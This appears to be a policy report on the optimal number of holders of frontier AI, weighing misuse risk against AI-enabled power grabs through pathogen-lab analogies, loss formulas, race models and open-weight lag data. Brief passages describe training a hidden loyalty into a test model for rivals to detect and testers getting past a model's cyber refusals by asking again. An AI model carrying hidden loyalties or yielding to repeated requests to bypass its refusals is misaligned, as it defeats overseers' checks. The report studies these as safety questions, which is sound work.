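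AI developers who estimate their own risk of misuse will probably face similar objections. An estimate built from a list of safeguards, each assumed to have a small chance of failure, can easily come out very low. A count of past incidents is cruder, but it includes failures that nobody thought to list.

The number of laboratories is also uncertain. Klotz and Sylvester assumed ten. Klotz (2019) later searched the abstracts of medical papers published between 2012 and late 2018 and found 17 relevant publications from laboratories in 14 organisations. Fourteen laboratories at the 0.2% rate would have a 24% chance of at least one escape in ten years. In *Managing Risks That Endanger Health*, Klotz used 42 laboratories, a broader group studying viruses that could cause a pandemic, and got an 80% chance of an escape within 12.8 years. That result implies a rate of about 0.3% per laboratory; at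 0.2%, the chance would be 66%.

### A warning about the total

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has made the same argument about American laboratories in general. Its report *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) warned that each new laboratory adds to the national risk of an accident, however small its own risk. One federal programme had 415 registered laboratories with the two highest levels of containment in 2004, 1,362 in 2008 and 1,495 in 2010.

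The White House science office disputed both that there had been an expansion and that it had increased the risk. GAO replied that its reasoning rested on "probability theory" and assumed nothing about the size of the increase. The reply is sound as long as new laboratories don't make the others safer. If the 1,495 laboratories of 2010 were each as risky as the 415 of 2004, accidents would be 3.6 times as common. The risk at each laboratory would have to fall by 72% to offset that increase. Newer equipment might conceivably achieve that, but the United States had no national standards for designing or running the laboratories.

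Part of the problem was that nobody was responsible for the total risk. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) explains that many agencies, universities and companies had each judged how much laboratory space they needed, but none had added up the risk. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, but it could happen even if each organization judged its own needs correctly, because each saw only its own small share of the danger. AI companies could likewise overlook the total risk if each considers only the few hundred more customers it is approving.

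The expansion began after letters containing anthrax spores killed several Americans in 2001 and the government responded by funding research on countermeasures. In August 2008 the Federal Bureau of Investigation alleged that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had carried out the attacks alone. If so, the government had responded to an insider's attack by giving many more people access to dangerous pathogens. The research may still have been worth the risk, since better vaccines would also protect people against natural outbreaks. AI developers make a similar trade-off when they give cyber tools to more defenders.

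Klotz and Sylvester wanted a temporary ban on the riskiest flu experiments, but no new burden on most pathogen research. For laboratories that did such work, they proposed remote sites, full-time technical staff and a period of quarantine after long shifts. These measures reduce the risk at each laboratory, or the harm from an escape, without anyone having to decide how many laboratories there should be.

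### Which features carry over to AI

Nuclear weapons, armies and pathogens differ from frontier models in ways that affect how much weight the evidence can bear.

| | Nuclear weapons | Rival armies | Pathogen laboratories | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders count the holders? | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Developers, yes; people with copied weights, no |
| Can a holder cheaply copy the capability? | No | No | Yes | Yes, if it has the weights |
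| Does fear of retaliation prevent harm? | Apparently, between states | Not reliably | Not accidents | Sometimes |
| Can investigators trace a harmful use? | Usually | Yes | Sometimes, after years | Usually under supervised use, much less often with downloaded weights |

Waltz counted seven nuclear states in 1981, including India and Israel, and there are nine today. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly because the materials are hard to make and the factories and tests are hard to hide. Waltz's optimism partly depended on that slow spread. Training a frontier model is also expensive and fairly visible, so outsiders can count the leading developers. But the finished weights are a file, which can spread much faster than the bomb.

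AI models are closer to microbes than to warheads or armies because they are easy to copy. A country that gives away a warhead has one fewer, and nobody can duplicate an army battalion overnight. A laboratory worker can grow more of a microbe from a tiny sample, which helps to explain why GAO found inventories of biological agents so difficult to control. Similarly, a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Each unnoticed theft adds an uncounted holder, so any risk estimate based on the known number of holders, n, will be too low.

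Deterrence applies least well to AI. A nuclear state can deter a stronger one with a much smaller and older arsenal. Waltz quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie: "Weapons that do not have to fight their like do not become useless" when better ones arrive. But AI models are often used against each other. If an attacker's model finds a flaw in a hospital's software that the hospital's older model missed, the older model has given the hospital little protection. Ten developers with very different capabilities are therefore less like ten nuclear powers than they might seem.

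Nuclear weapons are also nearly useless for taking power at home. Waltz asked of factions fighting over a country, "Who would they aim at?" An AI system could help a faction watch its opponents, break into ministries or replace officials who refuse to cooperate, without destroying the country the faction wants to rule. The long nuclear peace is therefore weak evidence about power grabs inside a state. The coup studies are more relevant, although most rival AI companies, unlike rival armies, have no soldiers to resist with.

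The threat of punishment deters misuse only by people who expect to be caught. A government can usually tell which country fired a missile at it, but after the anthrax letters, investigators took almost seven years to publicly name a man as the sole culprit. An infected laboratory worker may not even know that a pathogen has escaped. Someone who misuses a model through the developer's servers risks leaving a trail there. Running downloaded weights on a private computer avoids that risk, so the user has less reason to fear punishment.

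## Can an optimal number of holders be calculated?

Adding holders raises the risk of misuse but lowers the risk of a power grab if the holders check one another. Some number of holders between one and thousands may therefore minimize the total loss. That number is easy to calculate given the inputs, but all the inputs in the illustrative model below are assumptions.

### Both risks in one formula

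With n holders, the expected loss is

L(n) = M[1 − (1 − p)^n] + G × g × q^(n−1)

The first term is M, the harm of misuse, multiplied by the chance that at least one holder misuses the capability. The second is G, the harm of a power grab, multiplied by the chance that a grab by one particular holder, such as the leading developer, succeeds despite the other holders. Suppose M and G are both 1, so a loss of 1 means one full catastrophe, and that g is 10%, q is 50% and p is 1%.

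| Holders | Loss from misuse | Loss from a power grab | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.070 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.055 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.013 | 0.052 |
| 5 | 0.049 | 0.006 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 0.096 | under 0.001 | 0.096 |

The total loss is lowest with four holders. Adding another holder is worthwhile only while it reduces the loss from power grabs by more than it increases the loss from misuse. The second holder reduces the loss from power grabs by 0.050 and adds about 0.010 to the loss from misuse. The fifth reduces the loss from power grabs by only about 0.006 and adds almost 0.010 to the loss from misuse. With three or five holders, the total loss is only about 6% higher than with four.

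Engineers solved almost the same problem decades ago. Gell, Okuno and Shinofuji (1976) credit Barlow, Hunter and Proschan with finding the best number of spare units when each unit can fail in two ways. A relay contact, for example, can fail open, so that current cannot flow, or short, so that current cannot be shut off. A circuit of contacts wired in parallel fails open only if every contact does, but it fails short if any one of them does. Misuse by one holder resembles a single short, and a power grab that no other holder opposes resembles every contact failing open.

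In *Optimization design on reliability of three-state electrical redundant system*, Wu, Yao and Wang examined a circuit breaker with three such contacts. It looked almost perfectly reliable in an analysis that ignored shorts. When they included shorts, its reliability over a year was 98.86%, compared with 99.24% for two contacts.

Lecture notes from Auburn University give a formula for the best number of identical units. Adapted to the loss above, it becomes

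n* = ln[(Gg / Mq) × ln q / ln(1 − p)] / ln[(1 − p) / q]

With the inputs assumed here, n* is 3.84, which rounds to four. Wu and colleagues could recommend a number because they had failure rates for both kinds of fault, but nobody has such rates for AI holders. Evidence about p comes from lesser misuse and expert opinion, and the values of q used so far are guesses.

### How far the answer moves

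If g stays at 10% and the two harms stay equal, the best number of holders ranges from one to 25 across values of p and q that nobody can rule out.

| Chance that a holder misuses the capability (p) | Best number if q = 20% | Best number if q = 50% | Best number if q = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| 1% | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Making each holder ten times safer raises the best number of holders by only three when q is 50%, but can raise it by ten when q is 80%. As checks weaken, the best number rises at first, because it takes more holders to provide the same protection. Once checks are weak enough, extra holders add more risk than they remove. In the earlier example of a rival that must notice, keep up, be willing and be in time, q is 89.5%. With a p of 1%, the best number is then two, and the second holder lowers the loss only from 0.110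 to 0.109.

The relative size of the two harms matters as much as the probabilities. If a power grab would be ten times as bad as misuse, and the other inputs keep their original values, the best number of holders rises from four to seven. If misuse would be ten times as bad, it falls to one. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about the best number, because one thinks a permanent dictatorship would be worse than an engineered pandemic and the other thinks the opposite.

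Part of that disagreement concerns what people could recover from. Societies recover from most cyberattacks, but they might never remove a ruler whose army and police were machines. A pandemic that killed most people would be just as final. Using a single M for every kind of misuse hides this difference. The best number of holders may well be higher for a model that is dangerous only in cybersecurity than for one that is dangerous in biology.

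The length of time considered can also change the answer. Suppose a power grab is possible only during one brief spell of rapid AI progress, with g still 10%, while misuse can happen in any year. Over five years, a yearly p of 1% compounds to 4.9% per holder, and the optimal number of holders falls from four to two.

Estimates of coup risk seldom measure the formula's g, which is the risk with only one developer. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview first released as Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025), reports that Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups, puts their likelihood at about 10% over 30 years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.35% a year, which would make one holder best if p were 1% a year. But his estimate covers the world as he expects it to be, probably with several developers. Exclusive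 access makes a coup easier, so g should be higher than his figure, though nobody knows by how much.

If p is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, two holders give the lowest average loss, although the best numbers for those three values taken separately are seven, four and one. Four holders would do badly if p turned out to be 10%, with a loss of 0.356 compared with 0.200 for one holder. Choosing too few would add less loss. If p turned out to be 0.1%, one holder would mean a loss of 0.101, compared with 0.009 for seven. Someone who can't tell a safe holder from a risky one should therefore choose fewer holders than would be best for their middle guess about p.

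### When one more holder makes things worse first

The formula assumes that only one holder might try to seize power. If every holder might, the second term becomes roughly n × g × q^(n−1). With the original inputs, adding a second holder then raises the loss from 0.110 to about 0.120. The loss falls to 0.105 with three holders and reaches its minimum, 0.077, with six.

A government that admitted one holder at a time and stopped as soon as the risk rose would never get past the first step. It would have to admit at least two more holders at once to gain anything. But the case for six depends on q being 50%. If q were 80%, the loss would rise from 0.110 with one holder to 0.180 with two and 0.222 with three, and one holder would be best.

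There may also be no best number in the middle. Each extra holder multiplies the risk of a power grab by q and the chance of avoiding misuse by 1 − p. If q is greater than 1 − p, the chance of avoiding misuse shrinks faster than the risk of a power grab, and the loss is always lowest at one end of the range, with either one holder or as many as possible.

Suppose p is 10%, q is 95%, g is 10%, and a power grab would be 15 times as bad as misuse. In units of M, the loss is 1.60 with one holder, rises to 1.63 with five, then falls to 1.44 with twenty and keeps falling toward 1. Having many holders is better here only because misuse eventually becomes nearly certain, so adding more holders barely raises its probability but still reduces the risk of a power grab. To prefer many holders, a government would have to regard near-certain misuse as the lesser evil, which with these probabilities requires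 a power grab to be more than nine times as bad as misuse. If the two were equally bad, one holder would be best.

Such cases need very risky holders or very weak checks. With a p of 1%, q would have to exceed 99%, so a rival would stop fewer than one grab in a hundred.

### Holders who think alike

The formula multiplies the holders' chances of failure, which assumes that they fail independently. If there is a 30% chance that the leader gets too far ahead for anyone to stop, and each rival's overall chance of failing is still 50%, the best number of holders falls from four to three. The best number instead rises to five if the misuse risks are linked because all holders rely on the same safeguards, which fail 5% of the time and then leave each holder with a 20% chance of misuse. With both kinds of dependence, the best number is three.

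Holders' judgements may also not be independent, since they will increasingly rely on AI models to decide what is happening. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three different companies, on 568 questions with known answers. The errors of any two models had a correlation of between 0.74 and 0.82, so they tended to be wrong about the same questions in the same direction. Some of the models may have seen some of the answers in training, which makes the correlations harder to interpret.

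Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found a similar pattern in trading. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to a gap between price and true value. The remainder was so correlated across models that averaging over any number of them would still leave about half of a single model's variance. More capable models behaved more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Using several suppliers may therefore provide less independence than it seems to.

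When the models had good information, their agreement moved prices toward the true value faster. But when Ross and colleagues told every trading agent, through commentary, that its estimate of that value was 25–30% too high, pricing errors in markets with only AI traders grew to five to seven times the baseline. The researchers leave open whether the same thing happens outside finance. If it does, a company planning a power grab might need only one good cover story to mislead all its rivals' models.

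The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways. An attack that gets past one developer's safeguards may therefore work on another's, so the holders' chances of misuse may also be correlated.

### Holders who are not alike

Real holders differ, so who joins can matter more than how many do. In the original example, a fifth holder isn't worth adding if its p is 1%, but it is if its p is 0.1%, because it then adds only about 0.001 to the loss from misuse and still removes 0.006 from the loss from power grabs. A company with no means of stopping a power grab adds to the loss from misuse without reducing the loss from power grabs, however trustworthy it is.

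The type of access also changes p. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) rates releasing the weights as the form of deployment most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse, so the formula should not use the same n for ten organisations with the weights and ten with supervised use. Supervised users have a lower p, but they may do little to stop a developer that can cut off their access.

The formula also leaves out the good that holders do with a model, such as repairing software or developing medicines. If each holder brings a benefit worth 0.005 on the same scale, the best number rises only from four to five. But if the benefit is 0.010, as large as the expected harm from one holder's misuse, every additional holder is worth having and there is no upper limit. A holder that does more good than expected harm can be justified without appealing to the risk of power grabs, so the argument over numbers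 concerns holders for whom it is doubtful that the good exceeds the expected harm.

A developer can add supervised users later but can't recall weights it has given out, which is a reason to start with few holders. This doesn't justify keeping the number low, because a single holder might use the delay to gain a lead that later entrants could never close.

### Racing raises the risk for every developer

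So far p has stayed the same however many holders there are. That is unlikely for developers, because each may take more risks when it has more rivals. Suppose each new developer raises every developer's p by half a percentage point, so that p is 1% with one developer, 1.5% with two and 2% with three. The best number then falls from four to two. A company that only rents a model doesn't raise developers' p, which is a reason to count developers and customers separately.

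*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Each team has a randomly drawn level of skill and chooses how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its level of safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability of disaster rises in proportion to the precautions that team skipped, from zero if it took all of them to certainty if it took none. Each team chooses the level of safety that serves it best, given what the others choose.

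The risk depends on how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, how much the teams dislike losing to one another, and what they know. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*, when a team values a rival's safe success half as much as its own. In the middle columns, skill and cutting corners can each add the same maximum amount to a team's score. In the last two, the maximum from skill is five times the maximum from cutting corners.

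| What each team knows | Two teams, skill matters less | Five teams, skill matters less | Two teams, skill matters more | Five teams, skill matters more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only unskilled teams take large risks, and an unskilled team is less likely to win when there are more teams. When every team's skill is public, the leader takes more risks if the runner-up is close behind, and the top two tend to be closer when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams would usually help, as would making teams mind losing less.

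Their finding about information complicates the argument that rivals can check one another. A company has to know roughly what its competitors can do to notice a power grab, but in this model that knowledge makes the race more dangerous than if nobody knew anything. That danger seems to depend on how one models the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports that Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms that keep choosing how fast to advance, and found that hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back.

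Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster would harm a team no more than winning would benefit it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that assumption for a race between two states. If losing control of AI would be bad enough compared with the benefits of winning, pausing is in each state's own interest. A race is most likely when the two are nearly level and each fears the other's lead more than the catastrophe. If the same is true of companies, it supports Cotra's warning that keeping them level intensifies the race.

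In recent economic models, too, risk rises with the number of developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. A firm that dropped out would give up its chance of winning but still suffer from any catastrophe the others caused.

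But adding a developer can lower the risk if it behaves differently from the rest. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that in the same model, a government project that puts safety before speed could encourage private firms to be more careful. When there are only a few firms, giving them more computing power can also make them safer, because they then have enough for safety work as well as speed. The number of developers is therefore a poor guide to the risk without some idea of what each one wants.

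Gan models a race between companies during the period in which AI goes from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. In this model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan took the 75% scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and built the model to match it, so only the differences between the figures are results, and these depend on assumptions about how the prize rewards speed.

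In Gan's model, changing the rules can lower the risk more than changing the number of companies. Going from three companies to two lowers it from 75% to 53%. Keeping all three but holding them to the pace that is best for them jointly lowers it to 6%, though the period then lasts 69 months instead of 18. Someone who mainly fears racing may therefore gain more from a common speed limit than from a merger, and the limit wouldn't leave one company without rivals. It would have to bind every company, because each would still gain by breaking it. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan expects it not to slow the race.

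In the same model, companies would also slow to that pace if they all published their advances immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out. Immediate publication would also make each advance available to anyone who wanted to misuse it, a risk Gan's model doesn't include.

### An estimate of 10,000 to a million

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* gives a far larger best number than any of these. It estimates that between 10,000 and a million powerholders would give the best chance of a nearly ideal outcome, if each differs from the others as much as two randomly chosen people do. Powerholders here are the people whose values shape the long-run future after AI has transformed the world.

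One of several simple models behind the estimate assumes that a few people, whom Forethought calls bodhisattvas, want to use distant galaxies to create as much flourishing as possible. Equally committed rivals want the same galaxies for something else, and most other people don't care what happens so far away. Each additional powerholder makes it more likely that at least one is a bodhisattva. Once there are enough powerholders to include both bodhisattvas and rivals, adding more no longer changes the share that the bodhisattvas can expect. Forethought's rough guesses for how common bodhisattvas are range from one person in four to one in a million, so adding powerholders could remain beneficial until there are about a million.

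Another model concerns goods that everyone values a little, but less than their own private aims. If each person values such a good a thousandth as much as a private aim, at least a thousand people must contribute together before it is worthwhile for any of them. Having more powerholders may also help them correct one another's moral mistakes, though Forethought expects most of that benefit to come from the first 10,000, and much of it from having tens or hundreds instead of a lone dictator surrounded by flatterers.

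The fourth model has the same structure as the misuse model but adds "destroyers", any one of whom reduces the value of the future to zero. When the first model includes destroyers, increasing the number of powerholders helps only up to about 10,000. Forethought guesses that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer, and thinks it rather unlikely that a single actor could do so much damage.

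If each of 10,000 powerholders held a dangerous frontier model and had a 0.01% chance of misusing it, the chance of at least one misuse would be 63%. With a million powerholders, misuse would be practically certain. But the number of people who should share power can differ from the number who should hold such a model. Millions of voters could share control over what a handful of developers do without needing a model that can design a virus.

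Forethought warns that its result is very sensitive to inputs it could only guess, and that the result leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power. Its best guess is that the true optimum is higher than its models' estimates. It also notes that a small group that seized power would probably be far more alike than randomly chosen people. Five executives from one company might bring little more diversity than one, much as five companies with similar AI provide fewer than five independent judgements.

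### What a calculation can settle

An older dispute about guards shows how much a model's results depend on its form as well as its inputs. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan objected in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards might reduce security. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three reasons: one failure can disable the whole force, each guard may leave the work to the others, and people who feel better protected may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan's simulations supported two of the three. All three could apply to AI companies, which might, for example, each wait for another to confront a plotter.

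In one of Sagan's examples, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If each guard has an independent chance of stopping an attack, two guards are best, and six are useless. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each additional guard. The best number rises to five, and the force never becomes useless. With a multiplier of 0.95, protection climbs to almost 100% and stays there well beyond 15 guards. Bunn concluded that it was impossible to tell from first principles alone which curve was right.

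A calculation can show which inputs matter most to the number of holders: how often rivals would stop a power grab, how risky the next holder is, and whether holders fail together. It can also expose bad assumptions, such as that two holders must be safer than one. It can't determine the right number while p and q are uncertain by factors of ten. Nor can anyone simply choose n. The OECD counts eight developers that have reached what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, defined by model quality and price, compared with only two developers three years earlier.

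Better inputs would help more than a more elaborate formula. Bunn pointed out that nuclear facilities already stage mock attacks, which could be used to measure how well guard forces of different sizes perform. The guards know when a test is coming, which makes it less realistic, but the tests have still uncovered real weaknesses. AI companies could measure one part of q in a similar way: one company could train a hidden loyalty into a test model, and several others could independently try to find it. The share that failed, and how often they failed together, would provide measurements to replace a guess. The exercise wouldn't show whether a company that found such a loyalty in a competitor's real product would be willing to speak up.

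## How long can the number of holders be kept small?

The number of actors with a given capability usually grows, whatever limit anyone chooses, because rivals train models that match the first one, training gets cheaper, thieves copy weights, and some developers publish theirs. The formula for the best number of holders leaves out this growth and treats n as a number that can be chosen and kept. Matuschak (2023), in *Preventing AI proliferation seems hard*, called exclusive control by a few organisations an "unstable equilibrium" and also worried about all the former employees of the big AI companies.

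Suppose only one developer has a dangerous capability for six months. Five developers have it for the next six months, and 50 organisations for the six after that. Then someone publishes the weights of a model that has it, and 5,000 people start using them. If each holder has a 0.1% chance of misusing the capability in a year, the chance that someone has misused it is 0.05% after six months, 0.3% after a year, 2.8% after 18 months and 92% after two years. Almost all the risk comes in the last six months. The real figure might be higher, because nobody vetted the 5,000 users.

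### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) starts from the falling cost of training. Chips do more computing per dollar each year, and better algorithms need less computing to reach the same result. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

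Cheaper training has an "access effect", meaning more people can afford a model of a given quality, and a "performance effect", meaning the same budget buys a better model. For example, a large company might be the first to train a model with some new capability. A smaller company can afford to match it a while later, and eventually an individual can. By then, the large company has used the same fall in costs to train a much better model.

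The computing power that a dollar buys reportedly doubled about every two years, and the computing needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these rates would halve the cost of training a model to a given level of performance every six and a half months. Matching GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, would then cost up to about $8 million after two years and $170,000 after five. Language models may not follow the trend for image classifiers, so these figures are only a rough guide.

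Followers catch up with the leader when performance on a task has a ceiling, as it does in reading handwritten digits, because the leader can't improve any further. But leaders have also widened their advantage by spending more and by keeping their best algorithms secret.

Together, the two effects make both risks in the formula harder to manage. The access effect adds people who could misuse last year's capability, while the performance effect lets the leader keep exclusive access to this year's. A holder of last year's model counts fully towards n in the misuse term, but may do little to stop a power grab by someone with a much better model, even if the leader can't switch the older one off.

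When Pilz and colleagues wrote, most actors could get an advanced model only by training one or renting one from its developer. They treated published weights and theft as exceptions that let others avoid the cost of training. Published weights are now probably the fastest way for others to get an advanced model. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro became downloadable 64 days after a public model from Anthropic reached the same overall score. At the historical rate, the cost of training would have fallen by only about 20% in that time.

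### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

The 64-day figure comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. By 3 December the lag had reached 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

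Others have measured cybersecurity separately. Epoch AI collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its own in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Measured by | What they measured | Lag of the leading open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall score, December 2026 | 3 months |
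| Epoch AI | Overall score, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, two recent models, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, models released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |

The evidence is mixed on whether open-weight models are furthest behind in cybersecurity, as they appear to be in the table. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of a closed model from December 2025, and its cyber ability similar to that of one from February 2026. By that measure, GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall and four months behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's October estimate also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

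The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that compared results on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers tune their models to tests they can see. An average can also hide a larger gap on the hardest tasks. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind overall when it came out, by Raschka's count. But when the American and British institutes gave it 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws, it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, which is the most severe outcome. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the best closed models did so 20 times on average with their safeguards off.

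The lag between open-weight and closed models doesn't show a steady trend either. On one index, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that it shrank from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months in mid-2026. But in Raschka's data, Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024, and Epoch AI's average lag was three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Open-weight models seem to have stayed within a few months to a year of the public frontier for two years or more. The newsletter Interconnects says they are in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep becoming capable of new and more valuable tasks.

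The length of the lag depends heavily on what a few Chinese companies decide to publish. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, its next model, while it finished safety work. By delaying release, a developer that intends to publish its weights can still give defenders some warning.

The largest downloadable models need expensive servers to run, but people can rent servers. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's older models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro. Running a model privately at home becomes possible later. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

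The lag may be shorter for criminals than any of these figures, because a closed model's safeguards may stop them from using its full ability. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers overcame the refusals by asking again.

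### The gap to models that nobody has released

All these measurements count from the date a closed model becomes public. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer used a model for four months before releasing it, an open-weight model that matched it three months after release would be seven months behind the developer's first use.

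The gap to the developer's current internal model is even harder to estimate. Outsiders can't test that model unless the developer lets them, and a developer with a large lead may have commercial or political reasons not to disclose it. Past lags are also a poor guide to future ones when frontier models improve suddenly. AISI found some of the largest gains in cyber ability it had ever seen in two closed models from April 2026, one of them Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It cautioned that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make the same gains.

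The public gap matters more for misuse, because it shows roughly when strangers will be able to do what customers can do today. For a power grab, the internal gap matters more, because a government might see a three-month lag on public scores and conclude that no company is far ahead, even though one of them privately has a model that its rivals won't match for a year.

### What restriction buys

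*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers of advanced AI grows. It recommends also reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. On that view, keeping the number of holders small mainly gives society time to prepare.

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a 2025 essay, calls this time an "adaptation buffer". It runs from when people can see that a dangerous capability is coming, or that a frontier model already has it, until the capability is widely available. Toner was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into the models. She does not object to these measures in principle,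 but thinks they will fail if the aim is to stop the spread permanently.

Toner distinguishes policies that aim at the frontier from policies that aim at a fixed level of capability. Training at the frontier takes enormous computing clusters, so export controls on chips can plausibly limit how many actors do it. But the ability to help a novice attack a power grid is a fixed level, and it gets cheaper to reproduce every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. In the real world, enriched uranium stayed scarce. Even so, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out, stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took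 decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

There may be only a few frontier developers for years, but the capabilities that frontier models had last year cannot be limited to a small number of people for that long.

The value of the buffer depends on how defenders use it. In the example of the 5,000 downloads, delaying publication by six months only postpones the jump in risk by six months. But if defenders use the first 18 months to cut each holder's chance of causing harm by 99%, the risk over the six months after publication is about 2.5% instead of 92%.

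For cybersecurity, Toner suggests helping critical infrastructure operators rework their defences, building the best available models into widely used security software, and planning how to recover from large attacks. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing treatments that work against many pathogens. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these as a sketch.

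A buffer starts earlier if developers forecast a capability well, for example by running trials of how much their models help people with biology. Keeping the most capable models closed for some months, a form of restriction that Toner supports, makes it end later.

The buffer is hard to forecast. Toner thought in 2025 that it had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, and OpenAI had just reported that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. But in the trial by Hong and colleagues, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how novices performed in the laboratory. The buffer may have been longer than it looked, or novices may need more help than a chatbot can give. Early warnings that don't seem to come true also make it harder to get funding for later preparations.

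The larger problem is that the measures take very different amounts of time. A software company can repair a flaw in days, but hospitals may need years to replace old systems, and a universal flu vaccine would take longer than seven months to develop. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, particularly if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together. Someone might also find a way to make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She also doesn't think adaptation would work well against AI that escapes human control, because people have no experience of adapting to that.

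### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The first large test of how much warning defenders get came in software. PHP, a programming language that runs on nearly 70% of websites, had two flaws, either of which could let an attacker run code on a server without a password. In August 2026 the security firm Calif found a critical flaw in the language with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI had paid for. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google's security company Wiz independently found both flaws some weeks later, using the same model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

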